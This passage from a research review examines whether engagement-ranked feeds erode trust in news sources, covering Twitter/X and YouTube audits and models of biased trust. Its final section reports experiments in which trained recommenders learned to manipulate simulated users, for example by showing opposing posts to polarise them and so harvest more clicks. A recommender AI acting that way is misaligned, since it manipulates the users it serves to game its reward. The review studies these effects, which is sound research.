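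Each participant saw only one list per topic and had stated a political position beforehand, so the result does not depend on anyone changing their mind. The most committed users pushed items up the list, and milder users then clicked on them because they were near the top. A feedback loop can therefore operate across a population even when individual opinions do not change. The experiment varied personalisation and the reward for likes and shares together, but in the simulations that varied them separately, personalisation had the larger effect on polarisation. The estimates for single topics are rough because each topic had only three runs under each version.

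### Where trust would enter

None of these models contains a variable for trust in a source. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the closest thing is γ, the weight on a new article, which is the same for every article and never changes. In Davidson and Ye's model, an item's influence depends on how long the user watches it, which depends on the user's agreement with it, not on who made it. D'Ignazi and colleagues keep users' habits fixed and measure what they read.

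The same is true of *Social Learning under Platform Influence* (Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023), which also models the influence of friends. The platform shows each person whichever of two outlets is closer to their current opinion, while friends draw one another's opinions closer together. Disagreement tends to last when the platform's influence is strong, and consensus tends to form when it is weak and many friendships cross the divide. But the strength of each influence is fixed from the start, and Candogan and colleagues point out that their model has no notion of truth, so it can't represent how accurate a user thinks a source is.

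These models can still bear on trust, because a change in a user's beliefs can change how much the user trusts a source. In the earlier Bayesian example, a source that denies a claim becomes more trusted by a listener who doubts the claim and less trusted by one who believes it. If a feed turns a doubter into a believer, a newspaper report denying the claim will lower that user's trust in the paper instead of raising it. A myopic recommender could therefore reduce trust in a newspaper without showing any attacks on it, provided that the recommender does shift opinions and the newspaper's reports still reach the user.

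### What wins the next click on X

Many studies have found that hostility attracts engagement. A well-known example, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), covers Facebook and Twitter in the years before the 2020 US election. Its evidence is correlational, and it could not establish who was engaging. Perhaps people who enjoy political abuse choose to follow abusive accounts, in which case ranking explains little of the engagement.

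In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter to separate the ranking from those choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without seeing which set each came from. Differences below are in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of ratings among the chronological tweets.

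| What participants rated | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

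Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets in chronological order. Twitter's ranking at that time predicted ten kinds of response to a tweet, such as replying or lingering on it. So a system built around the next response did select angrier and more hostile material than people would have seen from their choice of accounts alone. This is good evidence for the first half of the next-click view but weaker evidence for the second, because participants reported their feelings immediately after each tweet and those feelings may have passed. The survey also asked about political groups but not about newspapers.

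A possible reason for the mismatch is that people reply to things they dislike. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values of 715 American users of X, such as caring for others or respect for tradition, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict slightly with them (−0.15). Users' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well. Their replies matched much less well, and Democrats' replies tended slightly toward posts that conflicted with their values.

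The X code published in 2023 weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a like. Someone who keeps defending newspapers in replies to attacks on them could therefore be shown more such attacks. Epstein and colleagues suggest a similar loop, though they have not tested it causally, and their data on personal engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If the loop exists, it can arise without any planning by the recommender. It would also make the contents of a feed a poor guide to its user's trust, because someone who trusts the press could have a feed full of attacks on it.

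### How the scoring rule treats unreliable sources

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system, using tweets from a collection of 40.3 million about the 2024 US election. They simulated how 2,500 tweets linking to low-credibility sites and 2,500 linking to mainstream news would spread under different scoring rules. They took the credibility labels from published lists and ratings of websites.

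X's score is a sum, so a high chance of one response can make up for a low chance of another. Under the 2023 weights, raising the chance of a like by 27 percentage points adds as much to the score as raising the chance of a reply by one point. This helps low-credibility sources because quick reactions make up a relatively large share of the responses they attract. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of replies, retweets and quotes combined on low-credibility tweets, compared with 46.4% on mainstream ones.

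Changing the weights rarely helped. Of 2,083 combinations that Li and Gao tried, 74.3% widened the exposure gap in favor of low-credibility tweets, and the weights that X published in August 2026 left it about the same. A rule that multiplies the total score by a number between 0 and 1 worked better. The number falls when the system predicts few replies and quotes, so a tweet can't rank at the top on likes alone. At a fairly demanding setting, this rule cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8%, and expected engagement per view rose.

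This advantage is relative to the alternative rule. On X itself, the average low-credibility tweet got only about a third as many views as the average mainstream one. The simulation also keeps users and predictions fixed, so it measures an immediate change in exposure and does not measure belief or trust. The alternative rule does not detect falsehood either. When a language model rated the claims in 400 of the tweets, the rule demoted the misleading ones no more than the others. Tweets that X's users had flagged with fact-checking notes relied less on quick reactions than similar tweets did, so the rule would demote them slightly less.

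The rule is based on the idea that a reply is a thoughtful response, whereas Epstein and colleagues suspect that many replies are angry. Both could be right about different posts. An article from an unreliable site may collect likes from people who never read it, while a claim that journalists are liars starts an argument. The rule would demote the article but might well promote the claim, which is the kind of post that matters most for trust in outside sources.

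### Creators who supply what the ranking rewards

The discussion so far has treated posts as fixed, but many people write them to be seen. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Jagadeesan, Immorlica and Lucier, 2024) models a platform as a game in which creators compete for recommendations. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much in tricks that raise engagement without improving the content. In equilibrium, when no creator can do better by changing strategy, higher-quality content also uses more tricks, and the paper finds the same pattern in Twitter data. In the model, users can end up worse off than with random recommendations, and making tricks harder to use can even lower the average quality of what people consume.

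An attack on a rival source can be a trick of this kind. Suppose a commentator can spend one day on a video accusing a newspaper of lying and get 10,000 views, or spend ten days on an investigation and get 40,000. The attack brings in 10,000 views per day of work and the investigation 4,000. The commentator will probably make more attacks, as will others who notice the difference. Even a ranking system that treats the two equally will then have more attacks to show.

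Creators can also plan for the long term when the ranking system optimizes only for the next click. A commentator whose audience gives up on newspapers may keep that audience for years, so Chaslot's argument that distrust leads to engagement applies to a single channel as well as to a whole platform. Rush Limbaugh's attacks on the mainstream media fit this pattern and didn't need a recommender. A myopic system that recommends such a creator's work to millions of people could have much the same effect as a long-horizon one, though the planning, and any intention, would be the creator's. None of these studies measured how often creators attack the press because it benefits them, so this remains a plausible extension of the model.

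It would also be hard to measure by comparing feeds. Milli and colleagues note that ranking influences what people post, and those posts appear in the chronological feed too. If creators have started writing angrier tweets to suit the ranking, both feeds in the audit contain those tweets, and the difference between the feeds understates the ranking's total effect.

### What would and would not help

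If this view is right, shortening a recommender's planning horizon would achieve nothing, because the system already considers only the next response. In the earlier example, calculating later clicks as though the user's habits stayed the same removed the incentive to lower trust, but that would not work here either. In the last column of the first table, item B scores highest under all three objectives.

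A longer horizon might even help. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, a system that planned ahead would have brought the user back from −0.30. On real platforms, quarrels may get replies today but wear people out over a month. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers about individual posts in the ranking can improve retention. If the posts that people say they don't want also drive them away, a system that counted later visits would show fewer of those posts. But if Chaslot is right that distrust of other media keeps people watching, counting later visits would also increase the system's incentive to show attacks on the press.

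The more direct remedy is to change which user responses determine the ranking. When Milli and colleagues reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. But this mostly removed tweets from the other political side and hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A reader who distrusts a newspaper might likewise ask for more posts attacking it.

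Random variation avoids having to decide which responses are good, but it reduces clicks. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, with the weights used above and a user who starts out neutral, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 cuts the shift in opinion from 0.45 to 0.25. The gain in clicks over random recommendation falls from about 20 percentage points to 6, so the platform loses more than two-thirds of the benefit of personalising to remove less than half of the influence.

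## The view that distrust starts with users themselves

Sceptics accept that some people who spend hours on feeds distrust newspapers and health agencies, but they think feeds are mostly not the cause. They argue that people arrive with opinions, judge sources by those opinions and choose posts and videos to match, so a platform would have many distrustful users even if its ranking had no effect on anyone. They also argue that the popular arguments against recommender systems are weak. As evidence for their view, they cite economic models in which fairly sensible people lose trust in good sources on their own, and studies of YouTube that compare what the software recommends with what users watch.

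### Shah's challenge and the replies to it

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, went through the most widely read arguments that recommender systems addict people or trap them in filter bubbles, and called them unconvincing in a 2021 forum thread. Many of the supposed problems seemed to Shah to be older than recommender systems. Shah also criticised an interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. The interviewer had pointed out that WhatsApp has bad outcomes too, despite having no recommender system, which suggests that something else is to blame. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible and said it was causing mass lynchings, as though this supported his argument. Harris also took changes that companies had made as proof that their critics were right. Shah thought it just as likely that the companies had given in to public pressure, whether or not the problem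 was serious.

Shah's broader complaint is that when a technology affects billions of very different people, an armchair theory about its effects is only slightly better than "a monkey throwing darts", and even mediocre data should override it. By that standard, Chaslot's chain of reasoning from distrust to viewing time is a hypothesis to test, even if the arithmetic works. Shah said nobody knows whether there is a major problem with recommender systems, and he described his own ideas as anecdote and armchair speculation too. The idea he found most persuasive was that people now see the other side's worst behaviour, selected from hundreds of millions of people instead of thousands, and haven't adjusted their intuitions. He attributed this to wider reach and more recording, though a ranking system that favours hostile posts would presumably make it worse.

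One commenter replied that some of the armchair theories were plausible enough to believe until data contradicted them. Another argued that companies have an incentive to invest billions in RL systems that keep people on their platforms, and that people can reasonably worry about a possibility without knowing that it is real. Shah agreed that this was a good reason to raise the hypothesis, but he didn't think it was a good reason to consider it likely, and he said the obvious next step was to find out whether it was true. Both sides wanted more research and differed mainly over what to believe in the meantime.

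Vendrov and Nixon's forum post had called for more work on recommender systems and listed political radicalisation among the side effects of maximising engagement. On 18 October 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such harms was "quite weak and speculative", but saying that their main argument did not depend on it. Vendrov said that some changes would be worth making anyway, such as ranking items by what users think of them on reflection. Shah objected that, without a clear problem to solve, nobody can tell whether a given change will help or harm.

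In the five years since the thread, researchers have collected some of the data Shah wanted, including in Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter. But the audit didn't measure trust in newspapers, so Shah's challenge still applies to that part of the argument.

### Judging sources by one's own reasoning

In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2025) offer an explanation for distrust that doesn't involve recommender systems. In their model, people learn whom to trust by comparing each source with their own reasoning, and a slight bias in that reasoning can lead them to trust very different sources.

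Each period brings a new issue, such as how well masks work or how much fraud there was in an election. The truth about it is a number, ω, which nobody ever observes. An agent sees a source's report on the issue and also has some reasoning of their own, which might involve thinking about how a mask stops droplets or remembering what happened at the local polling station. Every issue also has a conservative position, *r*, and a liberal position, −*r*. In the main case *r* is unrelated to ω, so neither side is right more often than the other. Four numbers then describe the source and the agent:

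- α, the source's accuracy: the correlation between its reports and the truth
- β, the source's bias: the correlation between its reports and the conservative position
- *a*, the accuracy of the agent's own reasoning
- *b*, the bias of the agent's own reasoning

The central assumption is that agents are certain *b* is zero, even when it isn't. Gentzkow and colleagues support this with psychological studies in which people overlook or underestimate their own biases. They also show that without some yardstick of this kind, an agent could never tell a source that is always right from one that is always wrong. The main results still hold if agents suspect themselves of a small bias.

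Over many issues, the agent learns how closely the source's reports match their own reasoning. That correlation is *a*α + *b*β. The first part arises because both track the truth, and the second because both lean the same way. An agent who believes that *b* is zero credits the whole correlation to the source's accuracy and divides by *a* to work out what that accuracy must be:

trust = (*a*α + *b*β) / *a* = α + *b*β / *a*

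Trust here means the correlation the agent expects between the source's reports and the truth. On the simpler question of whether an answer is above or below average, a source with a correlation of 0.8 is right about 80% of the time, compared with about 86% at 0.9 and about 53% at 0.1.

Suppose two agents both reason with an accuracy of only 0.10. One has a rightward bias of 0.08 and the other an equal leftward bias. Their trust in three sources works out as follows:

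| Source | True accuracy | Bias | Trust of the right-leaning agent | Trust of the left-leaning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Right-leaning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Left-leaning | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each agent trusts a mediocre partisan source on their own side more than a good neutral one, and thinks the other side's source is nearly worthless. The differences behind these judgments were tiny. The right-leaning agent's reasoning had a correlation of 0.09 with the right-leaning source and 0.08 with the neutral one. But someone who knows that their own reasoning is poor expects it to have a correlation of only 0.10 even with a perfect source, and so takes small differences as strong evidence.

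This process doesn't require the agents to start with opinions on particular issues, unlike the earlier Bayesian example, in which one denial lowered a source's standing with someone who believed the claim. But the agents' bias must be large compared with their accuracy. If both agents reasoned with an accuracy of 0.50 and had the same biases of 0.08, their trust in the right-leaning source would be 0.58 and 0.42, and both would prefer the neutral source. The argument is therefore most convincing for subjects that people can hardly check for themselves, such as vaccine safety, and less convincing for those they can easily check, such as the state of local roads.

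Gentzkow and colleagues then let agents revise their view of how well they reason. Biased agents become overconfident, because a source that shares their bias agrees with their reasoning more closely than it would if they reasoned as badly as they first thought. Agents whose bias equals their accuracy put the most trust in a source whose accuracy and bias are both about 0.71. They think this source is perfect, and their trust in a perfectly accurate neutral source is only 0.71. They also see the neutral source as biased against their side.

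To measure how far apart two opposed agents end up, the model takes a quarter of the average squared difference between their beliefs, which gives a number from 0 to 1. When each agent follows their most trusted source, and the market includes the source that suits them best, expected disagreement is

*b*² / (*a*² + *b*²)

This equals 0.5 when bias and accuracy are the same and 0.8 when bias is twice as large, and it approaches 1 as accuracy falls towards zero.

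American attitudes to the news are consistent with this view. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2020 Pew survey in which 75% of conservative Republicans said they trusted Fox News and 77% of liberal Democrats said they distrusted it. But the same figures would appear if people preferred agreeable news to accurate news. *Trust, Truth and Selective Exposure to Partisan News* distinguishes the two explanations by how people's choices change when they care more about the truth. If people choose like-minded sources because they prefer agreeable news, they should do so less. If they believe those sources are more accurate, their choices would stay much the same or even become more partisan.

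The Benton Institute's *Biased News Media or Biased Readers?*, a short digest of an experiment, also offers some direct support for the idea that people judge the news by a biased standard. It reports that readers' own biases distort their ratings of news articles, and that the people who most distrust the news media tend to be the most biased readers.

### Why a varied diet of news may not help

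In Gentzkow and colleagues' model, showing people a wider range of sources may not reduce distrust, because hearing only one side is not its only cause. They compare agents who follow one source with agents who see every source. When each side's ideal source is available, agents form exactly the same beliefs either way, so the two sides disagree just as much. Agents who see every source combine the reports in a way that matches what their ideal source would have said.

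Variety can also increase or reduce disagreement, depending on which sources exist. Suppose there are three sources whose reports contain no random error. One is neutral and perfectly accurate, and the other two have an accuracy of 0.6 and a bias of 0.8, one to the right and one to the left. The agents again reason with an accuracy of 0.10. The formulas in the paper give these levels of disagreement:

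| Size of each agent's own bias | Each follows only their most trusted source | Each sees all three sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

With a bias of 0.04, both agents trust the neutral source most. If they can follow only one source, they choose it and agree completely. If they see all three, they could still rely on the neutral source and be right every time, but each also gives some weight to the partisan source on their side because the blend fits their reasoning better. With a bias of 0.08, each would choose a partisan source more biased than they would like, and seeing the other sources moderates its influence.

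A lack of random error is a strong assumption, but Gentzkow and colleagues get the same blending when many imperfect sources make independent errors, which may better describe a social media feed. The result supports Nguyen's point that records of what people read can't rule out an echo chamber.

### Unfamiliar accounts and misjudged benchmarks

Feeds show users many accounts they have never heard of. In *Learning News Bias*, Hu, Kovach and Li (2023) model how people judge such accounts by comparing them with sources they think they understand. Their example is a Republican who grew up with Fox News and thinks it is more neutral than it is. He also underestimates the conservative slant in his own judgement and overestimates CNN's liberal slant. He is certain of these three beliefs but keeps an open mind about other sources.

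In this model, a report equals the truth plus the source's fixed slant plus random error. The reader compares sources over many reports until he has settled on a slant for each. His error about every unfamiliar source is then the same:

error = Σ γᵢ × (perceived slant of source *i* − its true slant)

The sum covers only the sources he was certain about. The weight γᵢ is larger for sources whose reports contain less random error. It equals νᵢ / (1 + Σν), where νᵢ is one divided by the variance of source i's random error.

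In this example, positive numbers mean conservative slant, and each of the three familiar sources has an error variance of 1, so each gets a weight of 1/4. The reader thinks Fox News's slant is 0.4 when it is 1.0, his own is 0 when it is 0.3, and CNN's is −0.8 when it is −0.5. The shared error is (−0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3) / 4 = −0.3. Every newcomer looks 0.3 more liberal to him than it is, so a neutral scientist who joins the platform appears to lean left. The reader's estimates of the truth are also 0.3 too conservative, because he corrects the reports he reads for more liberal slant than they have.

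This error depends only on the sources he was certain about, so adding more unfamiliar sources or making them more accurate does not change it. Fact-checking the unfamiliar sources would still help him by removing ordinary mistakes. More precise reporting by a familiar source can do harm. If Fox News's error variance fell to a third, its weight would rise, and the shared error would grow from −0.3 to −0.4.

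Hu and colleagues see their model as complementing that of Gentzkow and colleagues. In their basic version, readers know how noisy each source is and misjudge only which way it leans. Such a reader might still learn a good deal by allowing for the bias he thinks a newspaper has. Surveys of whether people "trust" a newspaper may not distinguish readers who do this from those who ignore the paper.

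### What YouTube recommends and what people watch

These models show how distrust could start with users, but not whether it does. The sceptics' best-known evidence comes from YouTube, where researchers have tried to separate the effects of recommendations from those of users' own choices. This evidence is about what people watch, which is only indirectly related to whom they trust.

Most early audits were poorly suited to testing this view. *Systematic review*, a survey of studies on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, notes that they mostly ignored personalisation and followed suggestions from a chosen starting video. Viewing records show what people watched, but not what they would have watched without the recommender.

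In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems by having bots copy real people and then diverge from them. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and chose viewing histories from 125 users. Thirty-two were almost entirely centrist, and 93 contained varying amounts of far-right content. The far-right group made up only 1.12% of all the histories they had sampled, so they deliberately and heavily overrepresented it.

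For each user, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, which gave YouTube the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the user had watched. The second always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the first 30 sidebar suggestions, and the fourth picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage. With repeats, this produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each.

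The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bots that copied the real users. The difference was small for centrist users, but it grew by 0.002 to 0.003 with each far-right video among the first 60 in the user's history. The typical spread of partisan scores across videos was 0.08, so 20 such videos would widen the difference by roughly half to three-quarters of that spread. The recommendations did not become more extreme as the bots kept watching.

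Hosseinmardi and colleagues also scored channels by how strongly their owners present themselves as anti-establishment, and found a similar pattern. This result is the most relevant to trust in outside sources, since such channels presumably often attack newspapers and public bodies. It suggests that YouTube's software was not steering these users towards more anti-establishment material than they were already choosing.

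In a second experiment, bots that had been watching far-right videos switched to videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, regardless of how long the earlier history was. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90 videos, and the homepage adjusted more slowly when the far-right history was longer. A user who changes their mind can therefore escape most of their old recommendations fairly quickly if they start choosing different videos.

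Other researchers studied real people and found broadly similar results. They recruited 527 YouTube users in autumn 2020 and recorded their recommendations through a browser plug-in, as Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes. Each person started from one of 25 assigned videos and clicked through 20 recommendations in a row, always choosing the one in the same position, such as the third. The researchers estimated each video's ideology partly from the political Reddit forums where people had shared similar videos.

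By the end, conservatives were getting slightly more conservative suggestions than liberals, but the two sets overlapped heavily. The study's term for this is a very mild echo chamber, though Nguyen would call it an epistemic bubble. Only 14 of the 527 users, about 3%, ended up with recommendations that were both extreme and narrow. A larger effect was that recommendations shifted modestly to the right for all users, whatever their politics. Audits conflict on the direction of this shift, and a later one that used 360 bots is titled *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*.

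Both studies count against the claim that YouTube's recommender routinely pulls ordinary viewers towards extremes. They provide much less evidence about the recommender Chaslot criticised in 2018, before YouTube's 2019 changes. Hosseinmardi and colleagues apply their findings only to the period after those changes, and point out that nobody outside the company can rebuild the earlier system to test it. Their data also exclude phones, and their bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days.

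The comparison with real users also doesn't show where their preferences came from. Hosseinmardi and colleagues measure a person's preferences by the gap between that person's viewing and the bots' viewing. According to Brookings, recommendations account for around 70% of all views on YouTube. Someone who learned to distrust the press from videos that YouTube recommended in 2017 would appear in the 2021 records as a user with a strong taste for such videos. Comparing this person's viewing with the bots' would correctly show that current recommendations were milder than that taste.

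Following recommendations at random also differs from choosing among them. Suppose 3 of the 30 videos in the sidebar attack the mainstream media. A bot that picks at random will watch one of them 10% of the time, but a user looking for one will find it every time. The recommendations are mild on average, but they still include what this user wants. The Brookings study deliberately removed user choice, so it can't show how often users pick out such videos.

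Sceptics would say that such a user would have found the videos anyway, and there is some evidence for this. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's viewing of radical YouTube videos closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. They also cite a study of Parler, a right-wing social network, whose users got their conspiracy theories from other sites after it closed. Demand that survives a platform's closure probably does not depend much on how the platform ranked its posts, though the platform may have helped to create that demand.

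### What a feed could still add

Feeds may still have an effect even if people can become distrustful on their own. In the model of Gentzkow and colleagues, how much two agents with opposed biases disagree depends heavily on which sources are available, even when their biases stay the same. If all the sources are unbiased, the agents do not disagree at all, because both choose the most accurate source and trust it equally. The same happens when a single outlet serves everyone, since it does best by staying neutral. When outlets can enter freely and earn more from viewers who trust them more, some become partisan, and disagreement rises to at least 0.5 if the agents' bias is as large as their accuracy.

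A ranking system can similarly change the sources people encounter, without creating any new outlets, by showing partisan commentators to people who would not have looked for them. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, for example, found a Republican skew in the videos that TikTok showed to its test accounts. The reports that users of such feeds compare are therefore not a neutral sample, though this finding does not show that these users change whom they trust.

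That matters because agents in the model learn about a source from how often it agrees with their own judgement. Suppose a user is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and a newspaper is right on 80%, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. If the newspaper were no better than a coin toss, they would agree 50% of the time. The user therefore has to tell a good newspaper from a useless one by a difference of six percentage points in how often they agree.

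Now suppose the newspaper publishes 100 reports, and the feed shows the user all 44 that they disagree with but only 44 of the 56 that they agree with. The agreement rate falls from 56% to 50%, and a user who doesn't allow for the selection will conclude that the newspaper is useless. The feed has only hidden 12 reports and hasn't shown any attacks on the press. If the feed instead hid six of the reports that the user disagrees with, the rate would rise to 56 / 94, or 59.6%, and the same user would think the newspaper was right 98% of the time.

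Which of these is more likely depends on what the ranking rewards. A system that weights replies heavily may favour reports that annoy people, while one that rewards clicks or likes may favour reports that please them. Users who visit the newspaper's own site will also see what the feed left out. The example is invented, but it shows that people's weak judgement, on which the sceptics' model depends, also makes their trust sensitive to small changes in which reports the feed shows.

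A feed might also affect the bias with which users judge sources. Gentzkow and colleagues take each agent's bias as given, and say that it reflects experiences from before the model begins. They suggest it could arise because some facts come to mind more easily than others, or because a person starts with complete faith in one news source. A feed could plausibly influence both by repeating certain stories or by making one commentator a daily habit. In their first numerical example, raising the right-leaning agent's bias from 0.02 to 0.08 would increase trust in the right-leaning source from 0.60 to 0.90. According to the Benton Institute's digest, people who habitually use more extreme sources are at greater risk of biased judgement. This is consistent with feeds influencing bias, but also with biased people choosing extreme sources.

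If trust in newspapers has fallen while people's reasoning has stayed much the same, fixed biases cannot explain the fall. Feeds are one possible cause, but so are changes in the newspapers themselves, politics, cable television and the number of outlets. If the sceptics are right, changing a person's feed should do little to their trust. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election fit that prediction, since changes to the feed barely affected political attitudes, but they lasted only a few months.

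Gentzkow and colleagues suggest improving people's reasoning through scientific literacy and giving more prominence to sources that both sides already trust. Neither remedy depends on feeds being harmless, and on a social media platform the ranking system largely determines which sources are prominent.

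## Whether a learning system discovers that changing users pays

A reward for changing users matters only if a recommender can learn to obtain it during training. Researchers have tested this by training recommenders on simulated users, whose preferences the researchers can observe exactly at every step. In the three main experiments, the systems learned to increase their reward by changing their users. But the researchers also wrote the rules for how those users change, and none of the rules covers trust in newspapers or any other outside source.

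### How selection can undo a short horizon

Making a recommender myopic looks like a simple way to stop it from investing in changes to its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed how this can fail. They built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move and earns these points:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
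|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Whatever the learner did last time, defecting earns it 0.5 points more now than cooperating but lowers its score in the next round by 1 point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating is like giving up a click today for more clicks tomorrow, and a truly myopic learner should not do it.

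With ordinary training, myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each was still trained only on its current reward. A learner that consistently cooperates scores 0 and one that consistently defects scores −0.5, so selection keeps the learners whose earlier moves raised their current reward. The same thing happened in a prediction task where guessing badly made later targets easier to predict.

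A company could produce this effect by training several myopic ranking models, giving each its own group of users for a month, and keeping the model whose users came back most often. None of the models would have learned to plan, but the company might well have picked one that happened to lower its users' trust in newspapers.

A system set to ignore future rewards can learn to act as if they mattered even without selection. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns, and set it to ignore future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it still settled on cooperating. When the learner usually repeats its last move, most of its data come from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, or defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. Its estimates therefore attribute the benefits of the previous move to the current one. This result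 is more fragile, because it appeared only when the researchers chose the learner's starting position and gave it one artificial memory.

The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner gives up reward to cooperate, the benefit then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours cooperation. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in most versions of the game, though it stayed as high as 20% with only ten learners and selection after every step. A platform could do the equivalent by rotating competing models among groups of users. If a model lowered one group's trust in newspapers, the next model assigned to that group would get the extra visits.

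The remedy did not work when Krueger and colleagues tried it in a simulated news feed. The feed had ten types of user and ten types of article, and a small neural network learned to predict which article each visitor would click. Two rules governed how users changed:

- loyalty → loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the article shown
- interest in that type of article → interest + 0.003, after which all of that user type's interests are rescaled

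The chance that the next visitor belongs to a given type is proportional to e raised to the power of that type's loyalty. Suppose all ten types start out equally common, and users of one type see 100 articles in which their interest is 0.5. That type's loyalty rises by 1.5, and its share of visits goes from 10% to about 33% if nothing else changes.

The network's predictions became accurate sooner when the researchers selected among 20 copies every ten steps, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. In most runs, a single type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps, which made the audience easy to predict. At equal accuracy, selection caused more change than ordinary training only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that a system must already predict fairly well before it can exploit its influence. Context swapping made little difference, probably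 because the copies of the environment became less alike and what suited one audience no longer suited another. Real groups of users differ from the start, which makes context swapping less promising for platforms.

These results also show that a feed can change the makeup of its audience without changing anyone's beliefs. If users who trust newspapers find the feed dull and leave, average trust in newspapers will be lower among the remaining users, even if no individual's trust has fallen. Researchers would have to follow the same people over time to tell whether individuals lost trust or the more trusting users left.

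### Polarising users first and collecting clicks later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a system that planned ahead, unlike Krueger and colleagues' feed, which predicted clicks without planning. They used Q-learning and gave future rewards almost full weight. The system made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned one point per click. Its inputs included how often it had recommended each source and how many clicks each had received, but not the user's politics.

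There were five users. The "strong left" one, for example, initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of posts from each of the other sources. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts was multiplied by a random factor averaging more than 1, though the chance could not exceed 75%. The same rule applied in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

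Annoying the user can increase total clicks. Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Thirty left-wing posts in a row would get 30 × 0.40 = 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Showing four right-wing posts first would raise this user's left-wing click rate to the ceiling, so those four posts and the 26 left-wing posts after them would get 4 × 0.10 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks. Even a much weaker effect would be enough. Starting with a single right-wing post loses 0.3 clicks, but a rise of just 2.6% in the click rate on all 29 later posts would make up for that.

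The trained system learned this strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist posts. It showed mostly right-wing posts in the second quarter, despite their low click rate, and mostly left-wing posts in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the rule didn't affect, mostly saw the kinds of posts they already liked. The strategy also appeared with simulated users that were not used in training. This is fairly strong evidence that the system learned to use its influence, since a system that just chose the most popular source would not keep showing posts that get few clicks.

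A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward. It chose sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with the one with the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that a system can earn similar rewards without exploiting its users, which makes the learned strategy more troubling. But the simple recommender also benefits from polarisation. Its ten random posts include three or four from the opposing side on average, and with a factor of 1.2 these would raise the strong-left user's click rate to between 69% and 75%. The comparison therefore doesn't show what a recommender could earn if it left users unchanged.

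The system's strategy also depends on how its users respond to opposing views. In the earlier model of Rossi and colleagues, a right-wing article pulls a left-wing reader to the right. A system that plans ahead would show this reader left-wing articles from the start, because right-wing ones would get fewer clicks now and later. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that a right-wing article pushes the reader further left, so their system learns to show right-wing articles first. Both systems would leave the reader further to the left, but a researcher who looked for only one of these strategies in a real feed could easily miss the other.

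Sparr (2022) takes up the same idea in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, but rewards simulated recommenders directly for moving users' political beliefs. This tests what a manipulative designer might achieve, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment rewarded only clicks.

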